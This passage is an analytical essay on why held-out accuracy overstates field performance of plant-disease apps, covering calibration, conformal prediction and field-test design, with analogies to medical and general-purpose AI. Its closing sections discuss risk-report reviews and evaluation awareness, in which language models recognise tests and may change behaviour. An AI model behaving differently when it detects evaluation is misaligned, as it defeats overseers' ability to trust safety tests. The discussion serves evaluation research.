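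Benabbas and colleagues didn't test the idea on farmers, and the misdiagnosed leaf is a doubtful example. They note that the photograph didn't clearly show the symptoms, so a farmer comparing the photograph with the description might find a good match. To catch the error, the farmer would have to notice something on the plant that the photograph had missed. The researchers also wrote the descriptions in advance, so the descriptions aren't based on the particular leaf.

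A chatbot could write a new description for each photograph, but the same model would produce both the description and the diagnosis. If the model mistook brown streak for mosaic, it might also describe mosaic symptoms that aren't there. Researchers could test whether descriptions help by showing farmers right and wrong diagnoses, with and without descriptions, and counting how many of each they reject. Descriptions that lead farmers to reject more wrong diagnoses are useful only if they don't also lead them to reject almost as many right ones.

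Heat maps have a similar problem. Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) found in *TinyCNN* that heat maps for networks trained on PlantVillage fell mostly on the background even when the diagnosis was right. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, the network correctly diagnosed a leaf with yellow leaf curl virus, although 55% of the heat map's weight lay near the edges of the image. A user who rejected every diagnosis with a heat map like this would reject right answers too.

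### Confidence on unfamiliar photographs

If users can't recognise errors themselves, the app might warn them by reporting low confidence. This works only if the confidence is meaningful. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To measure calibration, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

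ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 30 right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.4 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.24.

Xiang and colleagues measured this for a ResNet-50 trained on the 21 PlantVillage classes that also appear in PlantDoc, the collection of web images. They also tried temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs by a number T before the softmax function. A T above 1 makes the class probabilities more even, which lowers the confidence but never changes which class ranks first.

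| Test images | Temperature scaling | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | None | 99.73% | 99.82% | 0.002 |
| PlantDoc | None | 32.05% | 79.76% | 0.477 |
| PlantDoc | T = 1.18, set on PlantVillage | 32.05% | 76.05% | 0.440 |
| PlantDoc | T = 1.54, set on 199 PlantDoc images | 32.04% | 68.55% | 0.365 |

The network was almost perfectly calibrated on held-out PlantVillage images, but this did not predict its calibration on PlantDoc. There, the calibration error equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is possible only if the network was overconfident at essentially every level of confidence. Natij and colleagues describe their own model as well calibrated, but they too measured this on held-out images from the training collection.

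(Some of the apparent errors may be correct answers, because PlantDoc has unreliable labels. Xiang and colleagues also describe their test images as single leaves, but they started with 2,572 images, much closer to PlantDoc's 2,598 whole photographs than to its 9,216 leaf images.)

Temperature scaling can probably do better than the last row suggests. The 199 images used to set T came from the same collection as the test images, yet the average confidence was still more than twice the accuracy. Xiang and colleagues averaged the outputs of five related networks and arrived at a much higher average temperature of 4.10, which reduced the calibration error from 0.476 to 0.063.

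That group was still only 31% accurate. A program that gave every answer a confidence of 31% would be almost perfectly calibrated on the same images. Farmers would know not to rely on the app, but they couldn't tell which answers to trust. For that, right answers need to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

### Letting the model decline to answer

An app can also withhold a diagnosis when its confidence is low, which is called selective prediction or abstention. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes passing these cases to a human expert or a stronger model, or collecting more data. Coverage is the share of photographs the app diagnoses, and selective risk is the share of those diagnoses that are wrong.

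The table shows selective risk on PlantDoc for two of the systems that Xiang and colleagues tested. One is the ResNet-50. The other, their best at 80% coverage, averages five classifiers built on DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on unlabelled photographs. The table also gives the lowest risk possible at each system's accuracy, which the system would reach if every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one.

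| System | All answered | Surest 80% | Lowest possible at 80% | Surest 50% | Lowest possible at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 64.3% | 60% | 59.4% | 36% |
| DINOv2 group | 56.2% | 51.7% | 45% | 46.7% | 12% |

At 80% coverage, even perfect confidence scores would leave a high risk, because the models classify far fewer than 80% of the photographs correctly. The results at 50% coverage are more informative about the confidence scores. Declining half the photographs reduced the ResNet-50's risk by 8.5 points, whereas a perfect ranking would have reduced it by 32, so the model's confidence only weakly indicates which answers are wrong.

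Choosing a threshold is difficult too. When the threshold was set so that the ResNet-50 would answer 80% of photographs in PlantVillage, it answered only 5% of those in PlantDoc. When thresholds were set on PlantDoc images to keep the risk between 5% and 15%, the network answered about 0.3% of photographs, or five or six, and the average risk was 27%. Abstention also did little to stop the network from giving diagnoses for diseases that were not in its training data. A confidence threshold of 70% rejected 46% of images from such classes, but also 38% from classes the network had been trained on.

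Abstention helps only if someone else can diagnose the cases the model declines. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) uses crop disease as an example of a task where a model can acceptably abstain, because people can examine the ambiguous images. Where one extension agent serves 1,000 farmers or more, an app that declines half its cases may leave many farmers without a diagnosis.

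### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible diseases instead of a single answer, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. Melki, Bombrun and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction*, explain the method for agriculture. With a target of 90% and 99 calibration photographs, it works like this:

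1. Experts diagnose 99 photographs that played no part in training.
2. For each photograph, the program computes a strangeness score, for example 1 minus the share that the network gave to the correct disease.
3. The program finds q, the 90th smallest of the 99 scores.
4. For a new photograph, it computes the score of every possible disease and lists those with a score of at most q.

If q is 0.8, the list includes every disease with a share of at least 20%. A photograph with shares of 55% for early blight, 30% for late blight and 15% for healthy would get a list with both blights. If the same treatment works for both, the farmer doesn't need to know which one the plant has.

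The guarantee requires the new photograph and the 99 others to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. When all 100 scores are sorted, the score of the new photograph's true disease is then equally likely to be in any place. The list contains the true disease if that place is among the first 90, which happens at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, but a poor network produces longer lists.

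Farm photographs break the guarantee if they tend to get higher scores than the calibration photographs, because the new score is then more likely to fall in the last ten places. The method is often called distribution-free, but *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) warns against confusing this with robustness to distribution shift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, developed versions that give some calibration examples more weight and lose less coverage when the data drift. (In conformal prediction, coverage means the share of lists that contain the right answer.)

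*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a similar loss in models that predict chronic kidney disease. On a different patient population, the share of the models' lists that included the correct answer fell to 22–25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models almost always listed just one answer, so about three quarters of patients got a single, wrong prediction.

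In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) found that coverage fell below the target on tissue images from new clinics. The coverage guarantee also failed when they changed only how common each class was. Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored coverage. They add that the lists can be uninformative when there are few classes. With only "healthy" and "diseased", a program could reach 90% coverage by listing both for 90% of photographs and being wrong about the rest.

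Melki and colleagues, three of whom work for EXXACT Robotics, tested conformal prediction on farms, for weeds instead of diseases. They calibrated a network on images from one set of farms and applied it to ten new ones, aiming to include "weed" in the list for at least 90% of weed images. Coverage averaged 90% but ranged from 78% to 94%, and three farms fell below the target. On the farm with the lowest coverage, a sprayer relying on these lists would miss 22% of the weeds. *Group-Conditional Conformal Prediction via Quantile Regression Calibration for Crop and Weed Classification* (2023) also concludes that average coverage is insufficient for such uses.

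High coverage can also mean more spraying. Melki and colleagues reached their target with a rule to spray whenever "weed" appeared in the list. On one new farm, 24% of the images contained weeds, but the rule would have led to spraying in 69%. These figures come from calculations on images, not from sprayed fields.

Researchers have started to build conformal prediction into plant disease models. *MRC-Net* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) reports 98% accuracy on PlantVillage and 38.89% on PlantDoc for a model that can list several diseases. On PlantDoc, the disease it ranks as most likely is wrong for about 61% of photographs. To include the correct disease 90% of the time, the model would have to list more than one disease for at least 51% of all photographs. These lists would warn the farmer that the diagnosis is uncertain, but the farmer would still have to choose between the diseases listed.

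### Diagnosis apps in use

Some faults in diagnosis apps are easy for users to notice. A 2022 review, *Evaluating Plant Disease Detection Mobile Applications*, describes an app that labeled every imported picture unclear and another that attributed failures to the internet connection even when it was strong. The review concludes that most of the available apps had serious design flaws. Users can complain about a crash or an error message, but they may not complain about a wrong diagnosis that seems plausible, so good reviews in an app store are weak evidence of accuracy.

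The agricultural organisation CABI checked the Plantix app with its developer, according to CABI's PlantwisePlus Blog. In the cases counted, the right diagnosis came first 75% of the time and was among the top three 80% of the time. Showing three answers therefore supplied the right one in only a fifth of the cases where the first was wrong. Some diseases, such as foot and collar rot in peanut, proved unsuitable for diagnosis from images. The partners also reviewed the treatment advice for 19 diseases with local authorities in India, which matters because a correct diagnosis can still lead to bad advice.

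Plantix now covers nearly 800 combinations of crop and pest or disease, according to *Detecting and managing crop pests and diseases with AI*, published by GSMA, the mobile phone industry's association. Wider coverage reduces the risk that a farmer's problem is missing from the list, but it also gives the model more lookalikes to confuse. The number of combinations does not show how accurately the model diagnoses each one.

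Accuracy figures also don't show what farmers do with a diagnosis. Xiang and colleagues warn that mistaking a fungal infection for a nutrient deficiency could lead to the wrong chemicals, delayed treatment and unnecessary cost, but they didn't measure any of these. Mrisho and colleagues measured how well people and the app recognised symptoms, not what farmers sprayed or harvested. To measure the app's effect, researchers could offer it to randomly chosen villages and compare pesticide use and yields there with those in the rest.

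The benefit measured in such a trial may not match the app's accuracy. Mrisho and colleagues stress that success depends on farmers' access to affordable control measures, so a correct diagnosis of mosaic may change nothing if there are no healthy cuttings to plant. An app that is wrong a third of the time could still help farmers whose own guesses are wrong more often, provided its mistakes don't lead to costlier treatments than their own mistakes do.

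## Designing a test that predicts performance on farms

A model that labels 99% of held-out leaves correctly is useful to farmers only if six further assumptions hold, and each has failed in at least one documented case.

| Assumption | A case in which it failed |
|---|---|
| The test images are independent of the training images | Shibuya's cucumber model was 98.8% accurate on its training farms and 61.7% on others |
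| The test images resemble the photographs the model will receive | Ferentinos's laboratory-trained network was right on about a third of field images |
| The labels are correct | Experts in the Nuru study missed 9 of 44 plants infected with brown streak viruses |
| The metric tracks harm | Ramcharan and colleagues' 80.6% accuracy seems to leave out the leaflets their model missed |
| Users act on right answers and reject wrong ones | Farmers' own scores in the Nuru study suggest that they couldn't tell which answers to reject |
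| Conditions stay the same | A model of Punjab harvests filled in missing years well but forecast later years no better than a trend line |

The last case concerns harvests because none of the disease studies described so far followed a released model from year to year. Researchers can check the first four assumptions with photographs and diagnoses, but they need farmers to check the fifth and time to check the sixth.

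### How abstracts leave out the drop

Many readers see only a paper's abstract. The abstract of Mohanty and colleagues' April 2016 preprint gave the 31.4% accuracy on web images. The abstract of the journal version that September omitted both this figure, which appears only in the body of the article, and the earlier call for more varied training data. Even in the preprint, the significance statement, a short summary beside the main text, mentioned only an accuracy of over 99%. Both abstracts end by describing a clear path to smartphone diagnosis "on a massive global scale". The omission of the 31.4% figure may have had an innocent cause, such as a word limit, but it removed the abstract's main reason to doubt that conclusion.

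Abstracts from 2026 vary in whether they give the size of the loss. Ho-Lam and Nguyen's abstract gives their small network's score on PlantVillage, 98.88%, and mentions a "substantial robustness gap" on PlantDoc, but the PlantDoc score of 13.10% appears only in the body. The abstract of *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification* (2026) reports that 14 networks trained on public images lost an average of 0.21 in macro-F1 when tested in a commercial orchard, and that 12 of them got worse.

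In the *GreenAid* abstract, Talaat and colleagues say their system "bridges the gap" between laboratory performance and practical use, but in the limitations section they call the lack of a test on any other dataset their most significant limitation. There they expect a loss of 12–20 points in the field, while elsewhere in the article they put the gap between controlled and field conditions at 30–40 points. Applied to the system's score of 98.74%, these estimates would imply a field score anywhere from 59% to 87%.

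### Testing on PlantVillage alone in 2026

In *A MobileNet-enhanced diagnostic framework for accurate tomato leaf disease identification*, Bakheet, Almudayfir and Farag (2026) report that their network scored 95.76% on held-out tomato images from PlantVillage. They argue that because the dataset is large, consistent and widely used, other researchers can compare and reproduce the results more easily than with small, mixed field collections.

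These are good reasons for including PlantVillage in a study, but they don't support the abstract's conclusion that the model is "well-suited for real-world agricultural applications". Bakheet and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory conditions differ from those on farms, and say that they reduced the problem by pretraining the network on everyday photographs and randomly altering the training images. But Ho-Lam and Nguyen took both steps with a closely related network, MobileNetV2, and its accuracy still fell from 99.77% on PlantVillage to 28.57% on PlantDoc.

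Bakheet and colleagues also photographed 200 tomato leaves with a phone in natural light. They describe the accuracy on these images as consistent with the laboratory results but give no figure, and elsewhere they leave testing on farm images to future work. The figure would have been worth reporting, because at an accuracy near 96%, the standard error for 200 independent images is only about 1.4 points.

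### The case for curated benchmarks

A curated benchmark might still be useful if it ranks models correctly. It costs almost nothing to run, and a developer can choose the better of two networks without knowing how accurate either will be on farms.

The best evidence for this defence comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained models of many types on one dataset, then plotted each model's held-out accuracy against its accuracy on a shifted test set. The study covered more than 3,000 models. Both axes use a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point z on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. This spreads out scores near 100%.

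On many datasets the models fell close to a straight line. R², the share of variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for a remake of the ImageNet test set and 0.984 for satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region. The line fit less well for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, perhaps the closest of these tests to an unseen farm. There, R² was 0.881 for pretrained models and 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

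Miller and colleagues also prove that such a line can arise in a simplified setting. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the accuracies before and after the shift are then related by approximately:

z(after) = (α/γ) × z(before)

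If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5% and one with 99% falls to 94.8%, so their ranking stays the same.

The proof assumes that the random direction is unrelated to what the model learned. Moving from grey paper to a field background could violate this assumption by removing a cue the model relies on.

### When the ranking breaks down

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. One was Camelyon17, a dataset of images of tissue that may contain breast cancer, where the shifted test set comes from a new hospital. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. One possible cause is that images from the same slide or hospital are very similar. In a simulation with other images, filling the test set with near copies made the shifted scores much more variable. Farm photographs also include many images from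 a few places.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) showed that models with higher held-out accuracy can be less accurate on data from a new source. The team took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. For most of the networks, longer training slightly raised held-out accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern vanished when they pooled the networks and kept only the models trained for ten passes, which may explain why earlier studies missed it. They also found reversals of varying extent in four of five other datasets.

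The correlation between lab and field accuracy can turn negative when a cue helps in one setting and misleads in the other. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. Plant image collections with doubtful labels and varied backgrounds may meet both conditions.

### Whether the ranking holds for plant images

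*AgriPath* provides the clearest plant data. Mooraj and colleagues trained seven models on laboratory images alone, and the models' ranking nearly reversed between laboratory and field images. The rank correlation works out at −0.93, where −1 is a complete reversal. ConvNeXt-Tiny fell from first on laboratory images to sixth on field images, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from sixth to first.

This is consistent with Miller and colleagues, who also found that pretraining can put models on a different line. The seven models had very different pretraining, and the generative ones could name diseases missing from the laboratory images. The two convolutional networks, both pretrained on ImageNet, ranked in the same order in the laboratory and in the field. But a developer choosing among all seven by laboratory score would have picked one of the worst for the field.

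Ho-Lam and Nguyen's three networks ranked in the same order by accuracy on PlantVillage and PlantDoc. The smallest was clearly the worst on both. The other two, MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, differed by about eight images out of 8,146 on PlantVillage, and ResNet18 had a slightly higher macro-F1 on PlantDoc. The PlantDoc set had only 252 images, too few to determine which of two such similar networks was better.

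The Hosei group's comparisons are more worrying because they used farm images, and the models that did best on familiar farms were not the best on new ones. Taken together, the plant results support using a curated benchmark to discard a clearly weak model, but not to choose among models that all score above 95%. Even with a perfect ranking, a farmer wouldn't know how often the chosen model is right, because finding the line that relates benchmark accuracy to field accuracy requires labelled field images.

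### What a stronger test would include

The test should use farms that are not in the training data. If a disease occurs on too few farms for this, researchers can train and test on different seasons instead, as *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* does for a few diseases. This test is weaker because the field and perhaps the variety stay the same. Researchers should also check whether the training and test sets share images. Canoski and colleagues compare the decoded pixels of images in each pair of grape collections, which finds exact copies even when the filenames differ.

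An average can hide farms where the model fails, so a report should also show the spread across farms. The lowest score is a poor summary when each farm supplies few images. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on every one of 59 farms, with 20 images from each. By chance alone, the lowest farm score will usually be 60% or less. Evaluators could report the average accuracy on the lowest-scoring tenth of farms, then test the model on new photographs from those farms to see whether the low scores persist.

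Evaluators should report results for mild, moderate and severe symptoms separately, because an app that recognises only severe disease may be accurate on average but detect the disease too late to help.

A random sample may contain too few cases of a rare disease to measure recall precisely. If 2% of photographed plants have a disease, 1,180 random photographs will include only about 24 cases. If the measured recall is 80%, its margin of error would be at least 16 percentage points. A better design uses two samples. One includes extra diseased plants, to measure recall for each disease and level of severity. The other consists of photographs as farmers take them, to measure false alarms and the mix of conditions. Evaluators can then combine the results to calculate what share of alarms would be correct.

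Molecular tests can find infections that experts miss, but some of the infected plants have no symptoms visible in a photograph. Reporting the model's agreement with experts separately from its agreement with laboratory results would show which misses come from the model and which come from relying on photographs.

A prospective trial fixes the model, the confidence threshold and the analysis before anyone takes the test photographs. Paul did part of this for the rice benchmark by recording the analysis criteria before seeing the results. Farmers should take the photographs with their own phones, and the results should include photographs that the app declines to diagnose. Measuring whether the app improves harvests or reduces spraying requires a further trial with a comparison group.

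After release, the developer could have experts check a random sample of photographs each season. User complaints cannot replace this check. A retrained model needs a new field test even if its held-out score is unchanged.

### How laboratories validate plant disease tests

Plant health laboratories already have rules for this kind of problem. Standard PM 7/98, from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), lists several performance criteria that laboratories should establish for a test when they seek accreditation to diagnose plant pests and diseases. Each criterion has a rough counterpart for an image model.

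| EPPO criterion | Question for a laboratory test | Counterpart for an image model |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical sensitivity | What is the smallest amount of the pathogen it reliably detects? | What are the mildest symptoms it reliably recognises? |
| Analytical specificity | Does it detect the pathogen's different strains and ignore other organisms? | Does it recognise the disease's different forms and ignore lookalikes? |
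| Selectivity | Does the plant material affect the result? | Does the variety, plant part or background affect the answer? |
| Repeatability | Do repeated tests of a sample agree? | Do repeated photographs of a leaf get the same answer? |
| Reproducibility | Do results agree across operators, days and equipment? | Do answers agree across users, days and phones? |

We can't answer any of these questions from a single held-out accuracy score, but some field studies answer a few of them. For example, Ramcharan and colleagues compared mild and pronounced symptoms, and Mrisho and colleagues compared phones.

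The standard also distinguishes validation, which establishes how a test performs, from verification, in which a laboratory shows that it can achieve that performance itself. An extension service could similarly run a small local check before recommending an app that researchers validated in another country.

PM 7/98 is for laboratories and does not bind developers of phone apps. Laboratory staff also control how they prepare a sample, whereas a farmer may photograph the wrong leaf in poor light. An image model therefore needs to be tested across many farms and users, as well as against the criteria in the table.

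### A worked plan for 80% accuracy

Suppose an extension service wants to know whether an app is right about 80% of the time, with a 95% margin of error of 5 points. That takes 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 independent images. If the service collects 20 images per farm and results on the same farm have a correlation of 0.2, it takes 4.8 images to provide as much information as one independent image. The service then needs about 1,180 images from 59 farms.

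The plan could work as follows:

1. The service defines the use: the crop, the district, the diseases and who will take the photographs.
2. The developer hands over a fixed version of the app and lists the farms that supplied training images.
3. The service draws 59 other farms at random and spreads the visits over the growing season.
4. On each farm, the farmer photographs 20 plants that they would want diagnosed.
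5. Two experts examine each plant without seeing the app's answer. A laboratory tests the plants on which they disagree, along with a random sample of the rest.
6. The service reports overall accuracy with its margin, recall and precision for each disease, and the spread across farms.

Even if accuracy averaged 80%, it would vary widely between farms. A correlation of 0.2 implies a standard deviation of about 18 points across farms. If farm accuracies follow a beta distribution, a common choice for percentages, the app would be wrong more often than right on about one farm in twelve.

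The correlation is a guess, and if it were 0.4, the same 1,180 images would give a margin of 6.7 points. The service could estimate it from the first ten or fifteen farms and then add more farms if necessary. More farms in the same season would not show how the app performs in a wetter year, so dividing the visits between two seasons would be better.

The peach study's field test used 180 images from one orchard. With a correlation of 0.2 between images, they provide only about as much information about accuracy across orchards as five independent images.

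### Cost and who would pay

The cheapest number of images per farm for a given margin is √(F(1 − r)/(cr)), where F is the cost of a farm visit, c is the cost of each diagnosed image, and r is the correlation, so it is not always twenty. The table uses invented prices of $100 per visit and either $5 per image for expert diagnosis or $25 per image when every plant also gets a laboratory test. Every row gives a margin of about 5 points.

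| Images per farm | Farms | Total images | Cost with experts only | Cost with laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 246 | $25,800 | $30,800 |
| 5 | 89 | 445 | $11,100 | $20,000 |
| 10 | 69 | 690 | $10,400 | $24,200 |
| 20 | 59 | 1,180 | $11,800 | $35,400 |
| 50 | 53 | 2,650 | $18,600 | $71,600 |

When diagnosis is expensive, it is better to visit more farms and test fewer plants on each. Measuring recall precisely for every disease would cost more, because each disease needs enough cases of its own.

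Developers have little incentive to pay for such a test, because it might replace an advertised 99% with a much lower figure while competitors continue to quote their PlantVillage scores. Wrong diagnoses harm farmers, but few farmers could afford a test on their own. A pesticide seller might pay for one, but false alarms could increase its sales.

The most suitable funder is probably a ministry, donor or extension service that is deciding which app to recommend. It could require an independent field test before supporting an app and charge developers part of the cost. Several apps could be tested on the same photographs, so if ten developers split the $11,800 for the 59-farm plan, each would pay about $1,200. The organiser would have to keep the photographs private and run the models itself to stop developers from training on the test images. It would also need to replace some images each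 season, because developers could still learn from repeated scores and the diseases on farms may change.

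## What the farm cases show about testing general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, answers questions and carries out tasks in almost any field. Applying lessons from leaf classifiers to such models is an argument by analogy. It assumes three similarities, each of which needs its own evidence: tests don't match the conditions of use, users can't check the answers, and people read scores as measuring more than they do. The analogy also depends on whether the failures are peculiar to plants.

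### Pneumonia and sepsis models in hospitals

Two medical cases suggest they are not. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. They trained a network on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested it on held-out X-rays from both and on X-rays from Indiana. They measured performance by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

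| Test X-rays | AUROC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 looks like a failure in Indiana, but the network did about as well there as it did within either training hospital. Combining the two hospitals had inflated the first score. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so the network could gain by recognising the hospital, the shortcut that Geirhos and colleagues describe. A program that ranked X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861, and a network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sites. (The Indiana score is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.)

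Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut by building training sets with equal numbers of patients from each hospital and changing only how common pneumonia was at each. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on X-rays from the two hospitals it was trained on. When it was about ten times as common at one, the network's score at those hospitals rose, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana. This is stronger evidence of shortcut use than Noyan's count for Ferentinos's plant collection, which showed only that a shortcut was available.

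The second case, the Epic Sepsis Model, uses hospital records rather than images to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong and colleagues tested it independently in 2021 and found an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would miss 67, flag 33 and raise about 242 false alarms. Accuracy also varied by site. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, so the model did worse than guessing in at least one of them.

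Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, while the second trains on local data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, the new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. Local training may have helped, but Epic also changed the type of model. Precision remained low, and staff still received many alerts.

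The pattern therefore extends beyond plants, and even beyond images. But each of the medical models does one narrow task, as leaf classifiers do, so their failures don't establish that general-purpose models fail the same way.

### Test conditions and real use

For general-purpose models, the broadest assessment is the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts prepared with the support of over 30 countries and international organisations. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, the report explains that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* gives a milder version, that evaluations before release do not always predict behaviour in use, which would be true of almost any test. Neither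 summary measures the gap with figures comparable to the Hosei group's paired scores on familiar and new farms.

One reason to expect a mismatch is that nobody can list everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do, whereas the developer of a crop app can list the crops, diseases and districts it is meant for, then draw farms at random. Another is that, according to CADE, systems may solve advanced problems yet struggle with simpler ones, so scores on hard tasks don't establish how a model will do on easy ones.

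Developers could reduce the mismatch by testing on a random sample of real requests, with users' permission. Outsiders can't easily do this, since developers often don't share key information. The first similarity is therefore in the kind of problem, and the plant results can't be used to estimate how much performance a general-purpose model will lose.

### Reviewers who can't judge the answer

The International AI Safety Report also raises concerns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output without checking it enough. The Nuru study suggested a related problem, that farmers couldn't tell which of the app's diagnoses to reject even if they tried.

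Whether users of general-purpose models are in the same position depends on the task. A programmer can run the code a model writes and see many mistakes immediately. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar area of law can't test the answer that way. They can ask the model for its reasons and sources, but they may not know enough to notice when a source doesn't support the answer.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 95% of its right answers. If the reviewer also accepts 75% of the wrong ones, about 84% of the accepted answers are right, so the review has added little. If the reviewer accepts only 20% of the wrong ones, that share rises to 95%. Researchers can measure both acceptance rates by giving reviewers a mix of answers known to be right or wrong. They should test reviewers at several levels of skill, as in the Nuru study.

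Experts can also misjudge AI in their own field. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey about its internal use of models to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing response as a "no". The parallel to the farmers is indirect, because the survey was about what a model could do, not whether a particular answer was right.

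### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Plant researchers have often treated a held-out score as evidence of how a model will perform on farms. Developers of general-purpose models face a similar problem when they use test results to argue that a model is safe. In August 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk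 if there were one.

That doubt about detection is the closest parallel to the farm cases. A test supports a conclusion only if the result would probably have been different had the conclusion been false. Shibuya's same-farm test didn't meet this standard, because the strawberry and cucumber models scored almost the same on it, even though the strawberry model did fairly well on other farms and the cucumber model did badly. If Anthropic's methods would have indicated a low risk even when the risk was higher, their result is similarly weak evidence.

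The parallel with the farm cases is limited, because Anthropic didn't simply mistake a test score for proof of safety. Its *Risk Report* (2026) presents a long argument with many separate claims, and its list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR's review was limited too. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. A reviewer working only from a report can find gaps in its argument but can't run new tests to fill them. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted passages, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

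In its May review, METR had likewise agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. METR based its agreement partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations. Weak evidence for a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false, just as a score on PlantVillage doesn't show that a model will fail on farms.

### Models that recognise a test

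The analogy is weakest when a model can detect that it is being tested. A leaf classifier may give different answers for leaves on grey paper and leaves in a field, but only because the pixels differ. A language model can infer from a conversation that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and take this into account. The AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* states that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

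*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models distinguish tests from real use when asked. It used 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each record, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange probably came from a benchmark. The record's score was the share of answers that indicated a test. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

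Some of this success may come from how the records were chosen. Ordinary chats made up 76% of the tests but only 56% of the real use, and the rest were mostly coding sessions and other tasks in which the model used tools. A rule that labelled every chat a test would therefore have an AUROC of 0.60. The models did much better than that, but the records may differ in other ways that have little to do with testing. For example, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that which model had written the real-use records explained about 11% of the variation in those records' scores.

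The experiment also measures distribution shift, because the language model acts as the classifier in an estimate of Ben-David and colleagues' divergence. The high AUROC is therefore evidence for both the first similarity, that tests don't match the conditions of use, and a new problem that leaf classifiers don't have.

A model may recognise a test only when asked, or it may recognise one unprompted without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude.

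| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
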